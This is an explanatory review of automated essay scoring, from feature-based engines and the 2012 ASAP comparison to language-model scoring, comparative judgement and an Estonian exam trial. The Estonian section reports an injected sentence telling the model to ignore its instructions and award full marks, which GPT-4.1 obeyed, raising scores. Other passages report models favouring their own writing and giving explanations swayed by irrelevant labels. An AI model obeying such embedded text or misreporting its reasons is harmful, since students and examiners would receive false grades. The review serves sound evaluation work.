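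One study of e-rater, an automated scoring engine, used almost 2,000 school students who had each written two essays, and correlated the scores for the two. The correlation was 0.59 for e-rater and 0.58 for the average of two human raters, so e-rater was about as consistent as a pair of people. Word counts might also do well on this test, though, since a student who writes at length on one topic will often do so on another.

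Matching words does not capture synonyms. If good essays in the scored sample use "physician", an essay that uses "doctor" gets no credit for it. Latent semantic analysis, the method behind the Intelligent Essay Assessor engine, addresses this by representing each word as a vector. It starts from a large table of how often each word occurs in each of many documents, then compresses the table mathematically into far fewer columns. Words that occur in similar documents end up with similar vectors, even if they never occur together. The engine combines the vectors of an essay's words into one vector for the essay, and can score the essay based on the human scores of those nearest to it. Chung and O'Neil (1997), in *Methodological Approaches to Online Scoring of Essays*, contrasted this word-based approach with PEG's surface counts.

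The method made it possible to compare essays by content, but nobody can say what a single column of the compressed table means. It also ignores word order, so "ice is less dense than water" and "water is less dense than ice" produce identical vectors, although only the first is true.

Neural networks can take account of word order. Developers give the network the text itself, so they do not have to design features. Training adjusts the network's many internal weights until its output comes close to the human scores. In the more recent approach, called fine-tuning, developers start with a language model such as BERT, which has already been trained on a large body of general text, and continue training it on scored responses. The model begins with a good deal of information about how words are used.

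Williamson finds that experts can fully interpret only feature-based engines. Designers of these engines judge in advance whether the features are relevant to the skill being assessed, whereas with a neural network they have to investigate this afterwards. Fine-tuned large language models add further uncertainties, because they may not always give the same response the same score and the engine's developers don't control the text that the underlying model was first trained on. Some tools highlight the words that most influenced a score, but Williamson warns that these explanations can be misleading.

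### The 2012 comparison with human raters

The best-known test of commercial engines was the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) in 2012, which the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored. Nine testing companies entered their engines in one competition, and an open contest for software developers ran alongside it. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported the companies' results. The companies' competition used 22,029 essays in eight sets from six American states. The companies trained their engines on 60% of the essays, and each test set contained between 304 and 601 essays.

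The engines had to match a "resolved" score rather than an individual rater's score. States produced the resolved score in different ways, by combining the ratings or choosing between them. Shermis and Hamner published the QWKs below. Set 2 has two rows because raters scored its ideas and style separately from its grammar and spelling.

| Essay set | Score the engines had to match | Two humans with each other | Median engine | Range of engines |
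|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two ratings | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 2, ideas and style | First rater's score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First rater's score | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 |
| 3 | Higher of two ratings | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 |
| 4 | Higher of two ratings | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 |
| 5 | Higher of two ratings | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 |
| 6 | Higher of two ratings | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 |
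| 7 | Sum of two ratings | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 |
| 8 | Sum of two ratings | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |

The average QWK over the nine rows was 0.75 between two human raters and 0.74 for the median engine. Shermis and Hamner concluded that engines could score similarly to humans, and the University of Akron announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the comparison favored the machines. His main objection in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024; first published in 2013) is that the study compared humans with each other but compared engines with the resolved score. Where that score was the higher of two ratings, the engines were trained to predict a score that the raters were not trying to give. On set 5, the two raters' average scores were 2.31 and 2.35,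 but the average resolved score was 2.51. The engines' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54.

Only set 2 allowed a fair comparison between humans and machines, because its resolved score was the first rater's score. On that set, the second rater beat all nine engines on every measure. Perelman also objects that the best of nine engines will look good partly by luck, and that responses in five of the eight sets averaged about 100 to 170 words, closer to paragraphs than essays. Raters scored four of those five sets only for content.

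Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in 2013 that most of the criticisms didn't add up. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, and said the companies had let him test their engines only on the condition that he not run one. The team later released the test scores of seven of the nine companies. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (Perelman, 2017) reports that Shermis also disputed in 2014 how much the resolved scores mattered. But it cites a 2016 analysis by Bennett and Zhang that found the human raters more accurate. Bennett held a research chair at ETS, which sells e-rater.

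Perelman's main objection applies to the sets with summed scores. Uto's formula corrects for it by predicting how well a machine as accurate as one rater should agree with the sum. On set 1, the two raters agreed with each other at 0.73, so such a machine should reach 0.78, as the median engine did. For sets 7 and 8, the formula gives 0.78 and 0.68, and the median engine reached 0.77 and 0.68. On these three sets, a typical engine was about as accurate as one trained rater, although the published comparison put it well ahead.

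Exact agreement misleads in the opposite direction, making the engines look too weak next to the human raters. On set 1, the two raters gave the same score to 64% of essays, while the best engine matched the resolved score on only 47%. But each rater chose from six scores, while the engines had to predict a total with eleven possible values.

The ASAP training essays became a standard test for later systems. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, mention a recent review of language models in which 14 of the 29 studies used these essays. Results have improved since 2012. The strongest ASAP model in Uto's comparison averaged 0.82, against 0.74 for the median engine in 2012. The two figures are only roughly comparable because researchers now usually test on held-out public essays instead of the companies' original test.

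### Short answers

ASAP's second phase tested engines on short answers, and human raters did better than the engines. Shermis reported the results in *Contrasting State-of-the-Art in the Machine Scoring of Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2015). The contest used 25,683 responses to ten questions from secondary school students in three states. The responses were 22 to 58 words long, and human raters did better on both agreement rates and kappa, according to a review for Ohio's legislature, the Joint Education Oversight Committee's *Comparative performance of Artificial Intelligence Engines in scoring state assessments* (2018). Shermis had suggested that the best essay engines were ready to act as second readers on high-stakes tests, subject to further validity studies, but he said the technology for short answers needed significant development before testing programmes could use it routinely.

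A one-sentence answer is harder for an engine to score than an essay. Shermis explains that essay engines estimate writing ability as well as content, and that an essay gives them more text. Misreading one phrase may not change the score of a 400-word essay, but it can decide whether a one-sentence answer gets any credit.

One-word answers are the easiest case, and a simple rule can score them. In Williamson's example, the answer is "oxygen", and the principal examiner only has to decide which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol will do. Longer answers are harder to score because students can be right in ways that nobody predicted. Most students will write that ice floats because it is less dense than water, but one may write that water swells when it freezes, so a bucket of ice weighs less than a bucket of water. A rater who understands physics gives credit for this, but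 the several hundred typical answers used to train an engine may include nothing like it. An engine can also give credit to a wrong answer that uses all the right words, such as that ice floats because water is less dense. Fine-tuned language models cope better with synonyms and word order, but their training data still contains few examples of unusual correct answers.

Results from the 2012 study are consistent with this explanation. Set 6 asked students to describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed eight. The median engine's QWK was slightly above the two raters' agreement. Sets 3 and 4 asked students to interpret literary writing, for which there is no such list, and the median engine's QWK was below the raters' agreement by 0.05 and 0.09. All three sets used the higher of two ratings as the target score, so the choice of target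 cannot account for the difference.

### Data, transfer and the raters' habits

The main practical limit on trained engines is their need for scored responses. An essay engine typically needs a few hundred for each question, and each ASAP short-answer question came with between 2,130 and 2,999. A testing company that uses the same questions for years can collect that many. Williamson notes that exam boards in England write new papers for each session and almost never try out the questions beforehand, so no scored answers exist when students sit the exam. Examiners would have to score the training sample in the few weeks before results day. That would be a small share of the work for a GCSE with hundreds of thousands of entries, but for an A level with a few hundred candidates, examiners would have scored nearly every answer before the engine was ready. Most answers are also still on paper,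 and an engine needs them as digital text.

Developers would avoid much of this cost if an engine could score questions it had not been trained on. Attali and Burstein found that a single set of weights for a whole testing programme did as well as separate weights for each question, even without the two topic features. However, the single set was based on essays from all the questions, which shared a rubric and a similar kind of task, so the result is little evidence of how an engine would do on an unfamiliar question. Li and colleagues report that feature-based engines often performed poorly on different kinds of writing or in different contexts. In the ASAP study, the Lexile Writing Analyzer, which measured the general complexity of a text and was not trained on each question, had the weakest results of the nine engines. Its QWK was below the two raters' agreement on every set except the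 eighth.

Trained engines also reproduce the habits of the people who scored the training responses. If the raters in the worked example had given every essay one point less, regression would have produced the same weights with a constant of −0.5 instead of 0.5, and every later student would have lost a point. Such errors can do more harm than a single examiner's because they affect the whole cohort. Random errors, such as a rater being too generous to one essay and too harsh to the next, have little effect on weights fitted to hundreds of scores, so an engine can be more consistent than the raters who scored its training responses.

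An engine may even exaggerate a habit of the human raters. The Ohio review describes Perelman's analysis of the ASAP scores. On one set, essay length accounted for up to 80% of the variation in machine scores but only a little over 60% in human scores. The committee replied that a longer answer can contain more evidence of what the student knows, so a link with length is not in itself a fault. That would justify the raters' preference for longer answers, but machine scores were more closely linked to length than human scores were.

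A general-purpose language model that scores from a written prompt doesn't need a training sample for each question. Williamson describes the flexibility and expected savings as a very significant attraction.

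## How a language model is made to give a score

A teacher or testing company gets a score from a general-purpose language model by sending it a text, called a prompt, and reading the score from its reply. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) prints one such prompt in full, for an American exam in Chinese as a foreign language. The prompt first describes the task, in which students see four pictures of a boy who hides his mess under the bed when his father tells him to tidy up, and write the story in Chinese. The model is to give an overall score from 0 to 6 and a separate score on each of three criteria, of which task completion counts most. A student who covers only three of the four pictures gets 3 points, however good the Chinese is. The prompt ends with the rubric, two sample answers for each score, and then the student's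 own answer.

The rubric in this prompt doesn't fit the task, because it describes how well an "e-mail" covers its topic and the students wrote a story. A human rater might have questioned this, but the models returned scores anyway.

A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it reaches the place for the score, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, for example 0.6 for "4", 0.3 for "3" and 0.1 for "5". A setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 0 the model takes the most probable token, so the essay gets a 4. At a temperature of 1 it draws at random with those probabilities, so the same essay gets a 3 on about three runs in ten.

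A program then has to find the score in the reply, so the prompt usually specifies a fixed format. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, asked twelve models for compact structured data and could read all of the more than 110,000 replies. Some scores were not on the scale. For example, Brazil's school-leaving exam, ENEM, awards 0, 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 points on each of five criteria, but a model may return 100. Sunkavalli's program changed such scores to the nearest permitted value, or the lower one in a tie, so 100 became 80.

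### Variants of the prompt

The Chinese prompt includes scored examples, which is called few-shot prompting. Prompting without examples is called zero-shot prompting. Examples can show what standard of work earns a 3, which is unclear from a phrase like "generally organized", but someone has to choose them and score them well.

The prompt can ask for one overall score or one per criterion. If the model gives all the criterion scores in one reply, it produces each one with the earlier ones in the text, which may encourage a halo effect. Sunkavalli tried a separate request for each ENEM criterion on six inexpensive models. This lowered the typical correlation between criterion scores, after controlling for essay quality, from 0.31 to 0.16, but it takes five requests per essay instead of one.

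On a long scale, the prompt can tell the model to choose a grade band first, such as 60 to 69 out of 100, and then a number within it. This suits rubrics, which describe bands rather than the difference between a 63 and a 64. However, the second step cannot correct a wrong band.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on human scores, but this requires scored work, as the trained engines do. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on transcripts of mathematics lessons, scoring the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. Smaller models fine-tuned on 4,775 scored transcripts predicted the expert's scores more accurately than larger models given only a prompt with examples, although the smaller models' scores bunched in the middle of the scale. For essays, *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025)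 found that well-designed prompts brought language models close to a traditional engine.

### Short prompts, full rubrics and harsh scores

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, April 2026) tested how much a full rubric helps. It used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The models scored essays zero-shot, meaning without scored examples in the prompt, at a temperature of 0. One prompt named only the criteria and the scale, and the other included the whole rubric. The essays came from three public collections. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays by American school students, each with one overall score. ELLIPSE and DREsS have essays by English learners, scored on six and three criteria respectively.

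The middle-sized Llama, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), agreed best with the human scores on all three collections, ahead of a version almost six times as large.

| QWK, Llama 3.1 70B | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, one overall score | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| ELLIPSE, six criteria | 0.321 | 0.235 |
| DREsS, three criteria | 0.414 | 0.394 |

The 0.6 that the paper reports for strong open-weight models is therefore the best case, obtained with one overall score, the full rubric and the best model. The full rubric raised agreement for all five models on ASAP 2.0. On the other two collections, the short prompt gave higher agreement than the full rubric in seven of the ten comparisons, equal agreement in one and lower agreement in two. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria impose too many constraints at once.

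*SoK* (2026), a review of research on law exams, found instead that an analytic rubric written for the particular task improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else. The two findings may be compatible, because the rubrics give the model different kinds of information. A law rubric can list the issues that an answer to a specific question should raise, which the model might otherwise miss. The ELLIPSE rubric describes general qualities, such as flexible and effective syntax, much of which the name of the criterion already conveys.

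With both prompts, the models graded correctness more harshly than the human raters did. With the short prompt, the best model scored ELLIPSE essays 1.04 points below the human raters for grammar and 1.05 below for conventions such as spelling and punctuation, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the full rubric, the gaps were 0.95 and 1.03. For cohesion, the gap with the short prompt was only 0.12. Kucia and colleagues point out that human raters adjust their expectations for learners, but the prompts did not mention that the writers were learners, so the models may have judged them by the standard of an idealized native speaker.

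A model that is too harsh by a constant amount is easy to correct by adding that amount to every score. For grammar, the model's QWK was only 0.20. A calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that adding 1.04 to every grammar score would raise the QWK to about 0.49. The remaining disagreement is about which essays have better grammar, and adding a constant cannot fix that.

To know what to add, a school needs some essays with human scores. Kucia and colleagues calculated how many are needed to detect a bias by enlarging the sample five essays at a time until the 95% confidence interval for the average gap between model and human scores excluded zero. The median was five essays on ELLIPSE and ten on ASAP 2.0. But on ASAP 2.0, detecting the bias of the best model with the full rubric took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other, because its average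 gap was only 0.05 points.

These numbers show how soon a bias becomes visible, not how many essays are needed to measure its size. On ASAP 2.0, the best model's published results imply that the differences between its scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of about 0.86. With that spread, estimating the average difference to within a quarter of a point would take around 45 human-scored essays, and to within a tenth of a point around 280.

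Sunkavalli tested the correction on Brazilian practice essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. The uncorrected models' root-mean-square error averaged 191 points. Adjusting each model's scores by its average gap from the human scores on 10 essays cut this to 167. Using 30 essays cut it to 162, and using 100 cut it to 160. Most of the gain came from the first ten essays, but the remaining error was large. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had a passing human score but a failing score from one especially severe model. After correction with 100 essays, that model still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

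### Picking the better of two essays

A model can also compare essays without giving any of them a number. In comparative judgement, a judge looks at two pieces of work and picks the better one. Many such choices, by one judge or several, then go into a statistical model that places every piece on a single scale. The idea goes back to the American psychometrician Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, and the usual formula to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Each essay has a strength γ, and the probability that essay A beats essay B is:

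P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

If essay A has a strength of 3 and essay B a strength of 1, A should win 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of their comparisons. In practice, the strengths are calculated from the results. If A beats B in six comparisons out of eight, the strengths that best fit this result are in the ratio 3 to 1. If B then beats a third essay, C, in two comparisons out of three, B is twice as strong as C, so C has a strength of 0.5. A should therefore beat C 3/(3 + 0.5) = 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

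These indirect links matter because 30 essays make 435 possible pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes work by Liusie and colleagues in which counting wins did almost as well as Bradley–Terry when a model had compared every pair, while Bradley–Terry did slightly better when some pairs were missing. An essay wins more often when it is compared with weaker essays, and Bradley–Terry adjusts for this.

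Language models add a bias to the method because their choices depend systematically on which text comes first, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) explains. Showing the model each pair in both orders reveals the bias and lets the two answers balance out. The method gives only the order of the texts and the distances between them, so someone still has to decide where on the scale a pass begins.

No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, has used language models in its service since 2025. It had first asked them to score writing against a rubric, but its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports "big and inexplicable errors" even when the overall agreement looked good. The company's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the combined system had assessed nearly half a million pieces of writing by students aged 5 to 16, mostly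 in England.

In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, review the first year's evidence. They report that two people shown the same pair of creative pieces choose the same one about 85% of the time, and that a model and a person do so 82–83% of the time. The models' scores rose with pupils' age, as they should, and Australian pupils' scores followed the growth curve known from earlier research. When the company split schools between human and machine judging, results from one session predicted results in the next about equally well in both groups.

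The agreement rate is the best of this evidence, but it depends on how much the paired essays differ in quality, because a very good essay is easy to tell from a very bad one. The other checks are weaker because a machine that mainly measured length might also pass them.

Christodoulou also reads the essays on which people and models disagree most, and attributes most of these cases to people who pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting. The company has a stake in that conclusion, though an outside reader might reach it too. The company does acknowledge one serious fault. Before judging, a model transcribes the handwriting and sometimes improves the writing, which makes the work of children who can't yet spell or build a sentence look better than it is. A teacher at a customer school said that, for young writers, the school was thinking of giving AI no more than half of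 the judgements.

The company recommends that models make 90% of the judgements and people 10%, enough for people to see every essay twice. For a class of 30, that is 30 human judgements. The company says on its sales page that this takes a teacher six minutes, which allows 12 seconds to read each pair of essays and choose between them.

### Ten models compared as raters

Researchers can study a language model as they would a human rater, by measuring its severity and consistency as well as its agreement. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026, *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice*) did this for ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two emails in Chinese. Two certified raters and the ten models scored all 120 pieces, using prompts like the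 one about the untidy room.

The two human raters' QWK on the overall score ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across the four tasks. On every task, at least one model agreed with one of the raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other. But the best of the ten models was picked after the results were known, and each comparison used only 30 pieces of writing, so some of that lead is luck. No model was consistently the best, and GPT-4o's QWK with the second rater was 0.90 on one email task but 0.39 on one story task. On task completion, the criterion that counted most, no model agreed with either rater as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

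The first rater also prepared the models and took some of the examples from work that rater had already scored. The models' agreement with the first rater is therefore partly a result of this preparation, so their agreement with the second rater is a better test.

Jiao and colleagues measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when a rater puts the same students near the top on all four tasks. It was 0.71 and 0.81 for the two human raters, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 0.35 for Gemini 2.0. Alpha doesn't show whether a model would give the same essay the same score twice, and it falls if some students write better stories than emails.

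They measured severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the harshness of the rater from the ability of the student and the difficulty of the task. For two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, it takes the natural logarithm of the odds of getting the higher one and sets it equal to:

ability − rater severity − task difficulty − threshold for that score

Suppose a student has an even chance of a 4 instead of a 3 from a rater of average severity, which the statistical model sets at 0. With Gemini 2.0, the harshest rater at 1.25, that chance falls to 22%. With the second human rater, the most lenient of all twelve at −0.81, it rises to 69%. The two human raters differed by 0.61, and eight of the ten models differed from the first human rater by less than that, so a student would have gained or lost more from a change of human rater than from replacing the first one with most of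 these models.

The journal version warns against ranking the models from these results because the sample is small. The newest of the ten models dates from early 2025, so a ranking would be of little use now anyway. The lasting result is that models with similar agreement can differ quite a lot in how severely they score, as human raters can.

### Repeat runs, updates and withdrawals

Sunkavalli measured the same effects on a much larger scale. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times at a temperature of 0.7. Repeat runs agreed well. For nine models, the reproducibility of a single run was at least 0.80, where 1 means perfectly reproducible. The other three reached 0.80 when two runs were averaged. Scores varied less at a temperature of 0, and one model returned identical scores every time.

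Reproducible scores could still be wrong. On average, the most lenient model scored the essays 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest scored them 189 points below. Averaging several runs of a harsh model makes its scores steadier but does not correct the harshness.

A larger risk to consistency comes from the companies that supply the models. Five of Sunkavalli's comparisons tested an older model and its successor on the same essays with the same prompt.

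| Change of model | Average change in score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, scores would have fallen by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, with no change in the students' writing. Across the five model changes, agreement with human scores rose in two, fell in two, and changed too little in the last to count as a rise or a fall.

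Sunkavalli advises keeping a fixed set of essays and rescoring them on a schedule. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the 19-point shift needed about 100. With 100 human-scored essays for each version, the false decline between year groups disappeared on average.

Rescoring doesn't help when the old model is no longer available. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones, and the provider refused all twelve test requests that followed. An exam board in that position could not rerun the model to investigate an appeal. Open-weight models avoid this problem, because whoever runs one keeps a copy that changes only when they change it.

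Comparative judgement may also be less affected by model updates. If a new version scores every essay lower by the same amount, it should still choose the same essay from each pair. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) makes this argument about reviewing scientific papers, assuming the model's preferences stay reasonably consistent. If a new version gave weight to different qualities, its choices would change too.

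### What a model's written reasons show

A language model, unlike a regression formula, can write a paragraph of reasons for each score. These reasons may not explain how the model arrived at the score, though students and teachers may read them that way. If the model gives the score first, the score is already fixed when it writes the reasons, so they cannot have influenced it. Reasons written before the score can influence it, but they may leave out other things that did.

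Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared seven models' reasons for their scores with one human rater's on 30 of the Chinese emails. They converted each set of reasons into a vector and measured cosine similarity. If reasons determined scores, the model's reasons should be most like the rater's where the two gave the same score. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 where the scores matched and 0.62 where they differed by a point. For OpenAI's o1, it was 0.60 and 0.61. The measure is crude, since it treats two comments about vocabulary as similar even if one is praise and the other criticism, but the results don't suggest that agreement on scores came from agreement on reasons.

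A more direct test removes the evidence that a model cites and measures how the score changes. Bueno and colleagues asked language models to name the ten sentences that mattered most in each lesson transcript, then deleted those sentences one by one and scored what was left. They did the same with sentences chosen by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each sentence contributes to a prediction. Deleting the sentences SHAP chose generally changed the scores more, and more consistently, than deleting those the models named, which had a limited and erratic effect.

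A model's reasons for a score can also reflect information that has nothing to do with quality. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had models rank pairs of summaries and changed only the labels stating what kind of program had written each one. The rankings and explanations shifted towards the labels. The effect shrank when the models first had to record evidence with quotations for each criterion and then score from those notes alone. The equivalent for an essay would be a label with the student's name or previous grade, and leaving these out of the prompt removes the problem.

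Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied the internal calculations of 25 language models. They took strong answers from a Taiwanese English test and had another model damage each one in a single respect, such as grammar or vocabulary. Comparing a model's internal activity on the original and damaged versions gave them a "direction" for each criterion, and on the longer tasks these directions were partly distinct. They then pushed the activity along a direction while the model scored a damaged answer. For an answer with bad grammar, pushing along the grammar direction changed the score only slightly more than pushing along the vocabulary direction, with a difference of about 2% of the effect. A model like this could write separate comments on grammar and vocabulary while basing both scores on a single estimate of overall quality. The models were small and had no training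 in following instructions, so the result may not hold for the large models that schools use.

A model's written reasons can still help find its mistakes. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) analyses models that labelled classroom talk and justified each label. Explanations for correct labels tended to be short and point to something in the transcript, while explanations for wrong labels tended to contain hedging and extra words. A program could use these differences to predict which labels were wrong and send them to a person.

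Some providers of high-stakes tests limit what a language model can affect instead of relying on its explanations. Huang and colleagues describe the Duolingo English Test, which divides writing ability into several components. A language model's rating can count towards only one of them, so the company can measure how much of a student's final score came from that rating.

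## How closely language models match human raters

Published measures of agreement between language models and human raters range from zero to nearly perfect. Li and colleagues searched research databases and collected 65 English-language studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. In each study, a generative language model scored essays and the researchers reported at least one numerical measure of agreement with human scores. Li and colleagues read 248 abstracts and then 106 full reports, and rejected 41 of the reports, mostly for lack of a usable agreement figure.

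The synthesis mostly covers older OpenAI models scoring the English writing of teenagers and undergraduates. GPT-4 appears in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, but Claude in only five and Gemini in three. In 53 studies the essays were in English. Only seven studies used essays that tested knowledge of a subject such as physics, and only three focused on primary school pupils.

Li and colleagues recorded quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) where a study reported it, and otherwise a correlation. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across 38 studies, with most above 0.30. Correlations from another 22 studies ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, and many fell between 0.50 and 0.80. The remaining five studies used other measures. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average, because some studies reported a single figure, some a range over dozens of prompts and models, and some only their best result. Many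 of the QWKs are below the 0.70 that testing programmes usually require, and the evidence does not support a general conclusion that agreement is good enough.

Li and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spread. The students, languages and tasks differed, and so did the models and prompts. Computer scientists often try to get the best performance from a model, so they may have been more inclined to publish their best results. The human scores also varied in quality, so low agreement may reflect poor human scoring. Nobody yet knows how much each reason matters. They had planned to record whether each study used prompt engineering or fine-tuning, but dropped the idea because many reports were unclear about it.

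Agreement varies almost as much within some studies as across the whole collection of studies. Masikisiki and colleagues found correlations from 0.05 to 0.83 depending on the model, and Lee and colleagues found QWKs from 0.03 to 0.59 across combinations of model, prompt and essay set. A single agreement figure therefore means little unless the researchers report how many combinations they tried.

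### Estonia's trial exam

The Estonian study by Karjus and colleagues is unusually informative because it used real exam conditions, an official rubric and two human raters for every essay. The essays came from a trial of the national digital exam in spring 2024 and included 781 from grade 9 and 764 from grade 12. The researchers kept even the essays of students who did not take the trial seriously and wrote only a title or a poem.

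They sent each essay to a model nine times, once for each criterion in the rubric, so that the score on one criterion could not influence the score on another. Each request contained the task, the descriptions of the four score levels and the essay, but no scored examples. The model had to give brief reasons and then a score from 0 to 3. Scoring the grade 9 essays with GPT-4.1 cost around $20, or less than three cents an essay.

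The table compares each model's total, out of 27, with the average of the two human raters. The totals exclude the exam's extra weighting for content. The human average was 16.08 in grade 9 and 13.92 in grade 12.

| Grade | Model | Average gap from human scores | Mean absolute error | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9 | o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
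| 9 | GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 12 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12 | GPT-4.1, stricter prompt | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |
| 12 | GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

GPT-4.1 must have scored nearly every grade 12 essay too high, because its average error, ignoring direction, is barely larger than the average gap by which its scores exceeded the human scores. A prompt that told it to be less lenient narrowed that gap by only 0.41 points.

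The two models that scored both grades gave slightly higher averages in grade 12 than in grade 9, while the human average fell by more than two points. GPT-4.1 rose from about 17.8 to 18.6, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from about 15.0 to 15.7. The most likely explanation is that human raters expect much more of students who are three years older, and that the models raised their standards too little, even though the grade 12 prompts contained a stricter rubric. This makes the models' scores hard to correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 1.11 points too harsh on the grade 9 essays, but adding 1.11 points to its grade 12 scores would have increased its error, because it was already too lenient in that grade.

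To get the range used in the last column, Karjus and colleagues added up the lower of the two human scores on each criterion, then did the same with the higher scores. If one rater gives 3 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 3, both raters' totals are 4, but the range runs from 2 to 6. A model's total can therefore be in the range while differing from both raters' totals by several points. Even so, between a third and two-thirds of the models' totals fell outside it.

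The researchers also compared the models' errors on each criterion with how far the human raters were from their own average, and the two were close on some criteria, such as vocabulary. This comparison favors the human raters, because each rater's score makes up half of the average it is compared with. If the raters' errors are independent, a machine exactly as accurate as one rater would have an error about 1.7 times as large as the human figure. A model that comes close to the human figure may therefore be more accurate than a single rater. But a model can also get a small average error on a scale from 0 to 3 by giving nearly everyone a 2. A correlation or a QWK would distinguish the two cases, but the study used neither, so it is weak evidence of how well the models tell good essays from poor ones.

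#### Feature-based models and bias

Karjus and colleagues also built older-style scoring models for the five language and layout criteria. They calculated 108 features of each essay, such as vocabulary variety and the number of corrections a grammar program made, and used regression to predict the average human score. These models did as well as the language models or better, with the clearest advantage on spelling, punctuation and layout, especially in grade 12. The best punctuation model used only three features. The most useful was the number of missing punctuation marks, which had a correlation of −0.75 with the grade 9 score.

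Part of the feature-based models' advantage comes from the method. They could predict 1.5 when the two raters gave a 1 and a 2, whereas the language models had to choose a whole number. The researchers also picked the best settings using the same essays they report results on, which tends to make a model look better than it is. Still, scoring punctuation under the rubric is largely a matter of counting errors, and a program built to find errors should be better at that. The language models were not compared with feature-based models on the four criteria for content and structure.

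The "bias" that Karjus and colleagues report is the average gap in the table. It differed significantly from zero for every model except o4-mini. They did not test whether a model scored some groups of students more generously than others, although the data included each student's sex.

Two smaller experiments pointed to other weaknesses. In the first, a sentence added to the end of each of 100 grade 9 essays told the model to ignore its instructions and award full marks. GPT-4.1 raised its scores by 6.43 points on average, and by 16 for one essay. In the second, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 grade 12 essays and then scored them with the stricter prompt, giving 19 of them the full 27 points. Of the 764 student essays, one human rater had given full marks to only seven and the other to only two, and no essay got full marks from both. No person scored the 20 machine-written essays, so the result may mean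 that they were excellent or only that GPT-4.1 tends to score its own writing highly.

#### Is scoring with human oversight viable?

Karjus and colleagues conclude that language models can score these exams about as accurately as human raters, "always staying within the human score range", and that scoring with human oversight is viable. Their table shows that the scores did not always stay within that range. It supports the narrower claim that GPT-4o and o4-mini were close to the human average in grade 9 and missed individual totals by about a tenth of the scale. The models did this with a first attempt at the prompt, in a language with only about 900,000 native speakers.

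They propose two ways to involve people but tested neither. In the first, a human and a machine each score the essay and a moderator settles large differences. In Estonia, a 30% gap between two raters brings in a third. If that means 30% of the scale, or about 8 points out of 27, a machine score 4.68 points above the human's would not trigger a third reading, and the student would get an average that was 2.3 points too high. In the second approach, the machine scores first and people concentrate on borderline essays. GPT-4.1 would give a clear pass to an essay that people would place exactly on the pass mark, so the essay might go unread.

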